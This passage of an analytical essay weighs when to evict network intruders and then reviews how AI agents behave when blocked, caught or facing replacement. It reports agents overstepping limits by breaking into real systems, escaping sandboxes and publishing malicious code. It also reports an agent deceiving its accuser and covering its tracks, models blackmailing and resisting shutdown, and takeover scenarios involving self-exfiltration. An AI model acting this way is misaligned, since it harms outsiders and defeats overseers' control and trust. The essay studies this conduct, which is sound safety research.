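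| What Talos credits | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| The victim called in Talos within one to two days of first seeing the intruder's activity | About a third |
| Security staff acted within two hours of an alert | Almost a third |
| The US government or an IT contractor warned the victim | Almost 15% |
| Security software blocked or quarantined malicious programs | Over 10% |
| Access restrictions kept the intruder away from key systems | 9% |

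These figures can't show that speed made the difference, because every attack in the sample failed. If victims also acted within two hours in a third of the attacks that succeeded, acting that fast would be no advantage. Talos says it saw numerous victims who called later and suffered theft or encryption, but it doesn't count them. It most often attributes the failed attacks to the customer having hired Talos, but it sells this service and so has a commercial interest in that explanation. It also acknowledges that some intruders may have been brokers who planned to sell their access, in which case no ransomware attack was imminent.

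Even taken at face value, the study only partly supports expelling intruders at once, because a victim who calls for help within a day or two may still have time to prepare quietly. The cases in which staff acted within two hours are better evidence for immediate action. Some of those alerts came from early steps such as password guessing, when an intruder probably has few other footholds. Others came from later steps, such as creating a new administrator account for the whole network, when the intruder may have had many footholds.

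*The Forgotten Factor* (2023), by incident responders at the Finnish security company WithSecure, argues that ransomware has made it riskier to follow the older advice to wait for the right moment to expel an intruder. That advice goes back to a 2010 Mandiant report written with state-backed spies in mind. Such spies rarely destroyed anything unless a botched eviction provoked them, so defenders could investigate for a few more days at little risk. A ransomware gang may use those days to finish its attack.

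WithSecure also doubts that many intruders go dormant when they sense a response. It saw this only among politically motivated groups, in less than 1% of its cases. Most cases involve criminals, though, so the rate among politically motivated groups could be much higher. If such groups accounted for 5% of the cases, they could have gone dormant in up to a fifth of those. The figure also excludes any intruders that went dormant without WithSecure noticing.

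WithSecure's alternative is to accept an imperfect eviction and watch closely for whatever is left. When an intruder seems close to its goal, WithSecure recommends "best-effort" containment, such as resetting every password and restricting internet access, even if defenders don't yet know everything the intruder has touched. This depends on software that shows activity on each machine in real time. WithSecure estimates that investigators who have to collect and examine evidence from each machine are at least four hours behind, and some intruders observed by its monitoring service have used leftover access to spread in under 30 minutes. WithSecure has a commercial interest because it sells such monitoring, but the time difference would still be a serious problem.

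### The British Library, 2023

The British Library's defenders reacted quickly to the first signs of intruders, but they neither removed them nor prepared for their return. The times below come from the library's *Learning Lessons from the Cyber-Attack* (2024).

| Time in October 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 25 October, 23:29 | First trace of an outsider on the network |
| 23:32 | First sign of the outsider moving around |
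| 26 October, 00:21 | Monitoring software automatically blocks the activity |
| 01:15 | The IT security manager receives an alert |
| 07:00 | The manager passes the case to the infrastructure team |
| Later that day | The team resets the account's password and unblocks the account |
| 28 October, 01:30 | 440GB of data leaves the network |
| 07:35 | An employee can't get into the network and raises the alarm |

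The automatic block came 52 minutes after the first trace of the intruder. The security manager extended it, scanned for vulnerabilities and watched the logs, but saw no further activity. The infrastructure team examined the logs more closely and found nothing obviously malicious. About two days later, the Rhysida ransomware gang copied the library's data, encrypted its systems and destroyed some of its servers.

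The password reset evidently did not keep the gang out. The gang may have had another foothold, or it may have stolen the new password as well. The British Library can't tell exactly how the gang got in, because the gang destroyed too much evidence. The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, says in its *Statement on British Library's 2023 ransomware attack* (2025) that the attack escalated because an administrator account lacked a second login factor.

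This looks like the mistake the five countries warned about, in which defenders reset one password and the intruder continues by another route. Preparing in secret would not have helped either, because the library's staff did not realise they had an intruder. They had investigated an alert and wrongly concluded that it was probably harmless.

Nothing shows whether the intruder noticed the block. Anyone using the account at the time would have found that it stopped responding as they wanted, but they could have taken this for a routine security measure. The two-day gap fits both an intruder who hurried because of the block and one who had always planned to strike in the early hours of a Saturday. The library and its advisers believe the first visit was reconnaissance for the later attack, which makes the second explanation somewhat more likely, but they formed this view in hindsight.

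The library now recommends an in-depth security review after even the smallest sign of an intrusion. This might well have saved it in October 2023. But a large organisation may see small signs every day and can't review its whole network each time. A less demanding rule would be to keep a suspicious account blocked until somebody can explain what it was doing.

### MegaCortex, 2019

Responders at IBM had more success with preparation. *The day MegaCortex ransomware mayhem was averted*, by DeFir and Kessem, describes a case that seems to date from 2019. A client called IBM immediately after noticing traffic to an address associated with Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing defences that criminals also use to control machines.

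The responders installed monitoring software and found more compromised machines and stolen accounts. The intruders already had administrator-level access, and the evidence pointed to MegaCortex, ransomware that had recently been used to demand $5.8 million from another victim. DeFir and Kessem say that defenders in this position must be careful not to reveal what they know. Meanwhile, they should prepare to isolate machines, block the intruder's servers, disable the stolen accounts and reset passwords.

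The intruders attacked on a Saturday, at a time they had chosen in advance, a few days after the client first noticed the traffic. They began deploying the ransomware by hand, in batches, and aimed to reach more than 20,000 devices through the stolen accounts. The defenders contained the attack. At the British Library, by contrast, nobody raised the alarm until six hours after the data had left.

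This case shows that preparation can work, but it is weaker evidence for waiting. Evicting the intruders on Friday might have prevented the attack altogether. DeFir and Kessem don't explain why the responders let them stay until Saturday, or say how many devices the ransomware reached before the defenders stopped it. IBM would also have been unlikely to publish an article about the case if waiting had ended with 20,000 encrypted devices.

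The intruders apparently kept to their schedule, so the responders probably kept their preparations secret. The responders were somewhat lucky, because an intruder with administrator rights can see new monitoring software appear on the machines they control. WithSecure reports that some politically motivated intruders went dormant after responders installed such software.

### How much risk does waiting add?

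WithSecure tried to build a calculator for deciding when defenders should act. It gave up, partly because responders had not recorded the data the calculator needed. The numbers here are therefore invented, but they show what the decision depends on.

Suppose that defenders who act today have a 40% chance of missing a foothold, and that three days of quiet investigation would cut this to 10%. Suppose also that an intruder left with a foothold strikes half the time. Acting now then carries a 20% risk of a strike. If d is the risk on each day of waiting that the intruder strikes anyway, the total risk of waiting three days is

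1 − (1 − d)³ × (1 − 0.1 × 0.5)

At a daily risk of 5%, the intruder has a 14% chance of striking during the wait and a further 4% chance of striking afterwards through a missed foothold. The total is about 19%, slightly lower than the risk of acting now. At a daily risk of 15%, the total is about 42%, more than twice the risk of acting now. Waiting and acting now are equally risky when the daily risk is about 5.6%.

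Defenders can also wait less than three days. If each day of investigation reduces the chance of missing a foothold by the same proportion, one day reduces it from 40% to about 25%.

| Daily risk of a strike | Act now | Wait one day | Wait three days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20% | 13% | 8% |
| 5% | 20% | 17% | 19% |
| 15% | 20% | 26% | 42% |

At a daily risk of 5%, investigating for one day is better than for three because the first day achieves the most. Defenders who decide to wait should therefore reconsider often. WithSecure suggests every four hours.

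The risk of each day spent preparing depends on whether the plan stays secret. An intruder that reads the responders' email learns that an eviction is coming while it still has all its access, so defenders who can't yet communicate safely should set up a separate channel before they plan anything else.

Monitoring can change which option is safer. Suppose that defenders who expel an intruder can then stop half of the strikes that come through footholds they missed. The risk of a damaging strike falls to 10% if they act now, but only to about 16% if they wait three days at a daily risk of 5%. This is WithSecure's case for acting early. But defenders may also be able to stop strikes during the wait, as IBM's responders once did. If they stop half of those too, the risk of waiting falls to about 9%. The choice then depends on whether defenders are better at stopping an intruder they are secretly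 watching or one they have just tried to evict. An intruder that doesn't know about the defenders is probably easier to follow, but one that has lost most of its access can do less.

### Thieves, spies and insiders

In Secureworks' 2023 figures, about 33 of every 100 ransomware gangs had not struck after the first day and about 20 had still not struck after a week, which implies a risk of roughly 8% per day after the first. At that rate, waiting one day is about as risky as acting now, and waiting three days raises the risk to 26%. The risk from an unknown intruder is probably lower, because Secureworks counted only intruders who eventually launched ransomware. On the first day, though, the risk from a gang is so high that defenders can rarely justify waiting.

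Defenders should therefore usually act at once against a thief, especially one that has just got in, because it probably has few footholds that they could miss. WithSecure advises slightly more patience, allowing defenders to investigate for up to 72 hours if the thief is not close to launching its payload. It treats access to the backups, or control of the servers that check logins, as a sign that the thief may be close. It also warns against leaving a thief in the network over a weekend.

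Waiting makes more sense with a spy that has been in the network for months. A spy that has destroyed nothing in three months is unlikely to start in the next three days, so the daily risk of destruction may be well below 1%. The defenders' main worry is that the spy will keep a foothold and carry on, and three days of investigation would reduce the chance of this from 40% to 10% in the example. The spy can keep stealing data during those days, however. If it is about to reach something much more valuable than it already has, the defenders should at least cut off that part of the network.

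Defenders often cannot tell which kind of intruder they have found. WithSecure recommends that most organisations assume it is a thief until they have evidence otherwise. This is sensible because treating a spy as a thief may mean having to evict the spy again, which is less harmful than the opposite mistake, which could lose them the whole network.

An employer that plans to dismiss an administrator can prepare in secret more easily than most defenders, because it knows who has access and decides when that person finds out. It can list all the person's accounts beforehand and close them just before the dismissal meeting. Opexus left Muneeb Akhter's account open when it dismissed him and lost about 96 databases within an hour.

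Defenders can also quietly reduce the danger while they wait. The five countries' advisory suggests lowering a stolen account's privileges instead of disabling it when the intruder must not learn they have been discovered. This may still arouse suspicion, but an administrator's account that can no longer reach one server is weaker evidence of discovery than an account that no longer works. Meanwhile, defenders can draw up the full eviction plan, including who will carry out each step and how long it will take, so that they have a plan to use if the intruder strikes early.

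### What backups and separated networks change

Acting at once makes more sense when a network is divided into separate parts. If an intruder can reach only one part, the defenders have fewer machines to search and are less likely to miss a foothold. Suppose this halves the chance of missing one when they act now, from 40% to 20%. The risk of a strike then falls to 10%, while a three-day wait at a daily risk of 5% carries a 14% risk before the defenders try to expel the intruder. Separation also makes containment less disruptive, because the defenders can disconnect one part and keep the rest running, as Co-op did.

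Offline backups reduce the damage from a strike rather than its likelihood, whether it comes during the wait or after a hasty eviction. Losses that backups can't reduce, such as stolen data, then matter more in deciding whether to wait. Suppose the daily risk is 1%, so that waiting three days lowers the risk of a strike from 20% to 8%. If a strike would cost £10 million, waiting saves about £1.2 million on average, which could justify allowing a fair amount of further theft. If good backups reduce the cost of a strike to £1 million, waiting saves only about £120,000, and the theft may well cost more than that. An organisation with good backups therefore has less reason to delay eviction until it has found every foothold.

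Backups are much less useful without clean machines to restore them to. The British Library had secure copies of its digital collections, but the attackers had destroyed many of the servers it needed to run them. Some of its main software was also so old that the supplier no longer supported it, or would not run on the library's new, more secure systems. The recovery took several years and cost more than ten times the ransom demand, according to Databarracks' *Anatomy of a Crisis* (2026). The library's new design has backups that nobody can alter, offline copies and a properly divided network.

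## What do AI systems do when they are blocked, caught or about to be replaced?

Advice on when to expel an intruder assumes that a person is behind the intrusion and wants something, such as money or secrets. An intruder may now also be an AI agent, a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out its own steps. An agent may meet an obstacle, such as a refused command, learn that somebody has found out what it is doing, or expect its operators to shut it down or replace it. These situations are easy to confuse, and most of the evidence is about obstacles.

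### Attack agents that meet resistance

In *Stinging the Swarm*, Dell'Omo and Voltani (2026) had 2,400 AI agents attack a simulated industrial controller, the kind of computer that runs pumps and motors. All the agents used the same freely available language model, modified so that it no longer refused harmful requests. Every agent was told to read the controller's first few registers, which hold settings such as a motor's speed, and then write the highest possible value to every register it could reach. On a real pumping line, that could wreck the equipment.

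A filter in front of the controller refused the dangerous commands. If an agent kept trying, the filter classed it as hostile and silently moved it to a decoy that accepted everything. Dell'Omo and Voltani used the share of agents that ended up on the decoy to measure how often agents kept attacking after resistance. Each of four groups of 600 had different instructions about secrecy:

| Instruction about secrecy | Kept attacking |
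|---|---|
| Pose as a maintenance technician if questioned | 8% |
| Beware of honeypots, and trust only the register data | 12% |
| None | 26% |
| Never reveal your instructions or aim | 55% |

None of these instructions dealt with when to give up, yet the highest rate is almost seven times the lowest. A few sentences from the operator about something else evidently changed this model's persistence a great deal. The experiment can't show whether such instructions would affect other models as much, or how a model that still refuses harmful requests would behave.

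It is less clear why the instructions had this effect. In Dell'Omo and Voltani's own figures, the agents warned about honeypots were the most silent, but they persisted less than half as often as agents with no secrecy instruction. This contradicts the researchers' argument that agents which hide by staying silent also persist more. Perhaps the warning made the warned agents doubt that the attack was worth continuing.

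Some agents may also have been distracted from further attacks by a diagnostic form that asked about them. Nearly all of those with a cover story or no secrecy instruction filled it in. But the agents warned about honeypots rarely persisted either, and none of them volunteered anything on the form.

An AI defender that watches for intrusions and responds to them is a more active defence than a filter that refuses commands. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) tested an attacking agent in practice networks with and without such a defender. In a military intelligence exercise, the attacker took over all 16 machines without the defender and none with it. In a simulated company network, the defender reduced the number of compromised machines by 45% and slowed the attacker to about a third of its earlier pace.

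A smaller defending model noticed the attacker in the company network ten times sooner than the larger one did, but it failed to replace the stolen passwords and locked itself out. Because it did not evict the attacker, detecting it early did not reduce the damage, and the attacker took 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defender.

The attacker in the company network clearly kept going while a defender worked against it. But these results measure only how far it got, and a defender that closes security holes would limit that whether or not the attacker realised it had been noticed.

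### When the task becomes impossible

Some agents have also met obstacles outside the laboratory. In September 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an assessment of four incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems. Each model was doing a security exercise in which it had to find a hidden piece of data. It had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

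In two of the incidents, the model could no longer reach its assigned target. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 caused this itself by giving its target an address that conflicted with another machine's. It then tried to give up, but the command for ending the task didn't work, and it tried seven more times over the rest of the run. Between attempts, it looked for other ways to continue, broke into an outsider's machine and collected passwords. It stopped only when it had used up its computing allowance.

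An internal research model's target machine shut down automatically after 24 hours. The model searched for it and broke into neighbouring systems, which it mistook for other competitors' targets. It stopped when it eventually recognised the name of a real company. Stopping may have been luck, because when Anthropic reran the model from that point, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

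Anthropic then reran the task with new instructions that gave the research model a command for ending it, without penalty, if a fault had made it impossible. In every rerun, the model quit within four turns of losing its target. So at least some of the persistence in these incidents came from exercises that gave the model no way to quit. A human intruder can nearly always withdraw, so it is easier to draw conclusions from a human's decision to stay.

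The other two models were stuck on tasks they couldn't finish. Claude Opus 4.7 spent most of its session failing to find the hidden data, then attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target. Claude Mythos 5 decided to publish a malicious package on PyPI, the public site that most Python software comes from. It needed an email address the site would accept to register an account, so it tried many email providers and looked for a phone number and the money to pay for one. After more than a thousand further actions, it published the package. PyPI removed it within an hour, and the model was preparing another when the session ended.

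Anthropic calls this recklessness, meaning that the models kept pursuing their tasks even when doing so could cause harm. It found no attempt to conceal evidence in any of the four cases. This is only slightly reassuring, because nobody confronted the models while they were working, so they had no particular reason to hide anything.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes milder behaviour. For example, Claude submitted sensitive forms on real websites and reached data that should have required a fee or an access token. In most cases, it worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic says the real-world impact was minimal, but it has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations (Southern, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, 2026).

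The October report doesn't show how often Claude works around restrictions, because it collects unintended actions and leaves out runs in which Claude met a restriction and stopped. Simulated tests give a better estimate. Anthropic gave models tasks they could complete only by probing or breaking out of the isolated environment they were running in. Mythos 5 tried to cross the boundary in 59% of runs, compared with 15% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and none for Claude Mythos 5.1.

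### Warnings, refusals and questions

For the September assessment, Anthropic also replayed parts of the incidents with small changes to see whether the model would act differently. Some of the changes resemble the warning banners in the Maryland honeypot trials.

In one set of replays, the researchers added a notice to the real company's system saying that access was not permitted. Opus 4.7 acted on the company's system in about 69% of replays without the notice and 23% with it, and in nearly all of the latter it only read pages or data. A more forceful note from the operator reduced the rate to zero.

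The same sentence may work much better on an AI agent than on the simple programs behind most of the honeypot intrusions, because a language model can understand it. But Opus 4.7 had assumed it had permission. The notice may have less effect on an agent whose operator has ordered it to attack, because it would give that agent no new information.

The effect of a warning can also wear off quickly. Reminding Mythos 5 which systems were in scope made it stop 90% of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read. It stopped 55% of the time if it had taken one more turn since the reminder, and 40% of the time after three turns. Anthropic suspects that the model's recent activity outweighs the instruction.

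Anthropic has a program that can deny an agent's dangerous actions and tell it why. In a small number of replays, Mythos 5 often responded to a denial by trying a slightly different version of the same action, which the program denied again. Mythos 5 didn't attack the program itself in any sophisticated way. When Opus 4.7 was denied, it generally stopped attacking and went back to gathering information.

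The researchers also interrupted the replays with questions, which is closer to telling a model it has been noticed. When they asked Opus 4.7 whether it had permission to access the company's system, it said yes 75% of the time. When they asked who had given that permission and whether it covered a real company, it always admitted that it had overstepped.

Mythos 5 was more evasive. It sometimes admitted a small chance that it was harming real people. When researchers then asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission in 56% of cases and said its surroundings were certainly simulated. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%. It was also about twice as likely to acknowledge possible harm when told that no operator would read the answer (27% against 13%). This is the closest behavior to concealment in the September assessment, though Anthropic found no evidence that the model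 knew it was being misleading.

### An agent caught in public

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has documented a case in which somebody openly accused an agent of wrongdoing while it was still active. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a security exercise by seven models in July 2026. AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safety filters. In ten of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

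In the most serious run, Mythos 5 proposed adding malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the maintainer to accept it. A student in Texas, Sinan Can Demir, then warned the maintainer about the code, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*.

AISI reports that the agent responded to the public challenge by editing its earlier activity to look harmless, and that it considered starting again under a new identity. SC Media adds that it used a separate fake account to try to discredit Demir. The agent was therefore covering its tracks while fighting to stay, as some spies have done. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

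This is good evidence of track-covering in response to discovery. The agent made its edits to address a specific accusation, and investigators could also read its reasoning, which is rarely possible with human intruders. But an agent's written reasoning isn't always a reliable account of why it acts, as Mythos 5's answers to Anthropic's questions show.

The agent needed the project to accept its code to complete the exercise, and the accusation stood in the way. It was probably trying to get past that obstacle rather than avoid punishment. AISI says nobody instructed it to deceive anyone and describes the deception as a by-product of pursuing the task. The agent may also have thought the people were part of the exercise, though its motive made little difference to Demir and the maintainer.

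AISI's own staff discovered the agent without alerting it. On 28 July, security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test system. Within an hour, the team had found the malicious code, stopped every run and isolated the machines. Like Owen Flowers at his arrest, the agent had no chance to react.

One such agent can't show how common this reaction is. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports on simulated versions of the exercise. Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The attack therefore looks less like a freak event, but the results don't show how often an agent would hide the evidence after somebody objected.

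Agents also hide things when nobody has accused them. Anthropic has published case studies from 2026 in which agents altered records, hid a code change, mislabelled a transcript and coached a person to act for them. As with human intruders, a deleted or altered record is therefore poor evidence that the agent knew it had been noticed.

### When a model expects to be replaced

The best-known tests of how models react to the threat of replacement come from Anthropic's 2025 research on "agentic misalignment". The model worked as an email assistant at a fictional company. The emails it read showed that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon and was also having an affair.

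Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal an affair in 96% of the runs of one blackmail scenario, which the researchers had built to leave it few other ways of saving itself. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so equally often, and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 in 79% of runs. The Jerusalem Post reports the Claude result less exactly, as blackmail and other insider misconduct in "as many as 96% of tested scenarios". These figures show that many models were capable of blackmail under pressure, but they are almost no evidence of how often it would happen in an ordinary office.

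In a 2025 test, the non-profit Palisade Research gave AI models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that the computer would shut down when they asked for the next problem. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs. When Palisade also instructed it to allow the shutdown, it still interfered in 7 of 100.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda of Google DeepMind pointed out that o3 had conflicting orders, since it couldn't both finish the problems and let the computer shut down. When they made it clear that the shutdown took priority, o3 stopped interfering. This suggests that o3 interfered mostly to finish its task, much like the models in Anthropic's incidents. But in a later, larger set of tests, Palisade found that several models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered even when explicitly told not to. Unclear priorities therefore explain some of the resistance,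 but probably not all of it.

Another objection is that the models may have recognised these scenarios as fiction, where a blackmail threat harms nobody. The 2025 results don't fit this well, because Opus 4 blackmailed the executive far more often when it said it thought the situation was real (55% of runs) than when it said it was in a test (6.5%). However, what a model says about whether a situation is real may not be what drives its behaviour.

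The incidents of 2026 weaken the objection further. Mythos 5 repeatedly described the real internet as a simulation while it was attacking real systems. Anthropic showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to separate copies of the model, which judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly made that judgement for only about 1% of its actions. A model that misbehaves only when it believes it is in a test can still do real damage if it is mistaken. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model describes its surroundings as simulated.

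### Do newer models behave better?

Anthropic simulated security exercises and counted the runs in which a model took at least one severely harmful action, such as faking an identity or breaking into an outsider's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 33% and Opus 5 in 31%.

Anthropic says it has completely removed the blackmail behaviour from newer models, and believes the behaviour came from internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation, according to Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says*. But researchers and journalists have been writing about the blackmail scenario since 2025, so newer models may recognise it. Good behaviour in an unfamiliar scenario would be more convincing evidence that the problem is fixed.

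Anthropic and AISI have a similar dispute about the security exercises. They agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether newer models behave better because of improved training or because they detect that they are being evaluated, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only after saying that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in those tests. Nobody yet knows how they would act on a real network that they mistook for a test.

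### Which human responses have appeared?

AI systems have shown three of the five responses seen in human intruders:

| Response | Seen in AI systems? | Best or closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Early strike | No | None of these systems was holding an attack back for later |
| Track-covering | Yes | Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity after a public accusation |
| Destructive exit | Not clearly | Opus 4.7 deleted a real user's account, but before it lost access |
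| Withdrawal | Yes | The early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to end its task |
| Staying to fight | Yes | Mythos 5 tried to discredit its accuser; o3 interfered with its shutdown |

The lack of early strikes in these exercises is weak evidence that AI systems wouldn't make them. The agents took each step as soon as they could, so when they were discovered they had no planned step to bring forward. An agent might strike early if it had a longer plan and a reason to wait, but these tests included neither.

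The lack of a clear destructive exit is slightly more informative. Opus 4.7 eventually lost its access to the company's system, and Anthropic reports no attempt at revenge. The model had little reason to seek it, since wrecking the system wouldn't have helped it find the hidden data. A model that expects to be replaced may have more to gain from doing harm. In another of the 2025 scenarios, which Anthropic admits was extremely contrived, many models let the executive who planned to replace them die by cancelling an emergency alert. They did this to prevent the replacement, and the tests don't show what they would have done once they could no longer prevent it.

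## Would forcing an AI takeover attempt to start early make it safer?

The AI systems in those tests acted as soon as they could, but a more dangerous one might wait. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn". A misaligned AI, meaning one whose aims conflict with those of the people responsible for it, behaves well while it is weak and attacks without warning once it is strong enough to win. People could then learn almost nothing about its aims from its good behaviour in tests. Some writers hope that people can spoil such a plan by making the AI attack too soon. Others think a cornered AI would be more dangerous than those writers expect.

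Both sides rely on reasoning, toy models and fiction, because nobody has yet recorded an AI takeover attempt.

### The hopeful argument

The argument has four steps:

1. Strong defences make waiting risky for a misaligned AI.
2. The AI therefore acts before it is ready.
3. It fails, and people see it fail.
4. They respond by making later AIs safer, or by not building them.

The forum post *Can the AI afford to wait* supports the first two steps. An AI that waits may lose its opportunity, because further training might accidentally change its goal, or its developers might deliberately retrain it or replace it with a better model. The AI has to weigh these risks against how fast its chance of success is improving, much as intruders do in the timing model. The post concedes that an AI might learn to protect its goal from training. Retraining would then give it no reason to hurry, though the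 risk of replacement still could.

The blogger titotal (2024), in *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, also expects early attacks, but because some AIs will be overconfident. titotal simulated 1,000 AIs secretly preparing to attack. Each needs ten years but has to guess this figure, and the guesses spread around the right answer with a standard deviation of two years. The AI with the lowest guess attacks first, most often after about 3.8 years, which is far too soon. With only ten AIs, the first attack most often comes after about 7.5 years, and with three, the first attacker has a decent chance of being ready.

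These results depend on each AI making its own mistakes, but thousands of copies of one model would probably make the same ones. If the AIs shared 80% of the variance in their guesses, the first of 1,000 would attack after about seven years on average instead of three and a half.

titotal's model also leaves out the damage that a failed attack does. In the story that titotal tells to illustrate the argument, governments ban most AI development only after several rounds of failed attacks, one of which kills several thousand people. So even the hopeful version involves a lot of deaths.

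### What is a failed attempt worth?

An AI that calculates correctly will strike early only if this gives it a better overall chance of taking over than waiting would. Suppose its chance of success is 5% now and would be 20% if it survived until next year. It should wait if its chance of surviving is above 25%, and otherwise strike now. These invented numbers give the following results:

| Chance of surviving until next year | The AI's choice | Takeover | Failed attempt | Replaced without an attempt |
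|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Wait | 20% | 80% | 0% |
| 50% | Wait | 10% | 40% | 50% |
| 30% | Wait | 6% | 24% | 70% |
| 20% | Strike now | 5% | 95% | 0% |

Strong defences provide most of their benefit before they are strong enough to provoke an immediate takeover attempt. Cutting the AI's chance of surviving from 100% to 30% reduces the risk of a takeover from 20% to 6%, and also makes a failed attempt less likely. Cutting the AI's chance of surviving further, to 20%, reduces the takeover risk by only one more percentage point but makes an immediate attempt certain.

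Nobody learns anything when a misaligned AI is quietly replaced. *Making deals with early schemers*, a 2025 paper by Julian Stastny, Olli Järviniemi and Buck Shlegeris for the AI safety research group Redwood Research, opens with a story about this. A misaligned AI realises that it is too weak to take over, so it never tries and only sabotages some safety research. Nine months later, its developers deploy a stronger successor that is also misaligned, and AI takes over.

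Suppose the next AI also poses a 20% risk, but people halve that risk if they have seen a failed attempt. Provoking the first AI then lowers the combined risk from about 22% to about 15%. If people don't respond, the combined risk falls by less than one percentage point. About nine-tenths of the benefit therefore depends on people responding, which is the fourth step of the argument. If they do respond, provoking the AI is worthwhile in this example as long as the average failed attempt does less than about a ninth of the harm of a takeover, but that limit drops to about a ninetieth if they don't.

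### Would people respond?

titotal is optimistic about this. The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed about 3,000 people and changed airport security for decades, and Chernobyl set back nuclear power despite a surprisingly low death toll. An AI that deliberately killed people would presumably frighten the public at least as much.

Shlegeris and his co-authors are more doubtful. They briefly consider tricking an early AI into attempting a takeover so that decision-makers would insist on much stronger safety measures for later AIs, but they think this is unlikely to work. They don't explain why in detail. One likely problem is that a staged attempt would look less alarming than a real one, because sceptics could say that the researchers set the AI up.

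Another problem is that evidence of misalignment may be ambiguous. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes a fictional company that catches its misaligned model, Agent-4. Researchers notice that Agent-4 gets better at some safety research when they add random noise to it, as if it had been using its abilities to sabotage the work. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it often thinks about deception and takeover. Each sign could have an innocent explanation, and a Chinese competitor is only two months behind. In one ending, the committee overseeing the company votes 6–4 to slow down, while in the other the company carries on and AI eventually kills almost everyone.

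Real incidents have had mixed effects so far. After the Claude break-ins, Anthropic restricted its own tests but kept developing new models. The restrictions were a sensible way to fix one weakness, but the hopeful argument depends on a much larger response. Some people do change their minds, though. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the commentator Zvi writes that until the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, he would have called it premature to force AI companies to slow down.

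Good defences may weaken the response to a takeover attempt by stopping the attempt before it looks frightening. A log entry showing that a model tried to copy itself is much easier to dismiss than a blackout. titotal also warns that a laughably bad attack could make people complacent. If developers then train away the behaviour they saw, the remaining misaligned AIs may be the ones that hide better.

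### The case that an early attempt is more dangerous

An AI that expects its developers to shut it down or retrain it has little to lose by fighting. In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 accepts shutdown without resisting. Kokotajlo now calls this a flaw in the scenario. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario from his group, the AI Futures Project, he writes that Agent-4 "just rolls over and dies" and that it would more realistically find some way to resist.

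The follow-up describes what that might look like. Agent-4 expects its developers to discover its misalignment, so it lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The United States shuts it down, and China later freezes its copies, but Agent-4 has already sent others to commercial computers around the world. It then publishes itself on the internet and offers to help foreign governments, and more than a dozen accept. It also works with terrorist groups to make viruses.

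Agent-4 and its Chinese ally put their chance of a takeover at only 10%, and would probably lose an all-out war. But they can do so much damage that the United States and its own AI agree to a settlement, which gives the two misaligned AIs three-quarters of space and so most of what they want.

Destruction may well require less capability than control. An AI would have to keep power stations and chip factories running and stop people from organising against it in order to rule, but it might be able to do enormous harm just by helping somebody release one dangerous virus. AI Futures Project argues that misaligned AIs would concentrate on whichever fields make attack easier than defence.

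But an AI that attacked early would probably still need people. If it killed the engineers who maintain the electricity grid, its own computers would soon stop. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the AI releases its biological weapons only in 2030, after robots have built an economy that can run without humans. An AI that attacked before then would gain much more from threatening mass destruction than from carrying it out. Threats can still go wrong, especially if the AI has to make the first one convincing.

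The scenario is fiction, and its details are far less certain than its vivid style suggests. Kokotajlo thinks its events move a little too fast and end a little too well, although he says similar things happen quite often in the group's war games. Still, the scenario shows that the hopeful argument holds only if the AI both fails to take over and lacks the means to do great harm while failing.

### How far does the comparison with intruders hold?

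The behavior of network intruders is useful evidence about anyone who has secret access and fears losing it. Intruders differ from a misaligned AI in several ways, and most of the differences make an early AI attempt look worse.

**Fear of punishment.** Many thieves and spies hold back because they fear prison or embarrassment. An AI whose developers would delete it merely for deceiving them faces no extra penalty for violence, like the thief in Stigler's example. Unlike most humans, the AIs in the follow-up scenario are also willing to risk annihilation for a large enough prize. Threatening an individual copy may achieve nothing. In *AI 2027*, single copies of Agent-4 don't mind being shut down, and only the group tries to preserve itself. Developers could restore some deterrence by storing misaligned models and deleting only those that did serious harm. This would work only if the AI believed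 them and cared whether it was stored or deleted.

Most thieves lose little by leaving because they can find other victims. An AI can leave only by copying itself to computers that its developers don't control. Agent-4 at first treats this as a last resort because it would have little computing power there, no powerful allies, and no excuse if somebody caught it. Victims are usually relieved when an intruder leaves their network, but an AI that escapes may be beyond anyone's reach.

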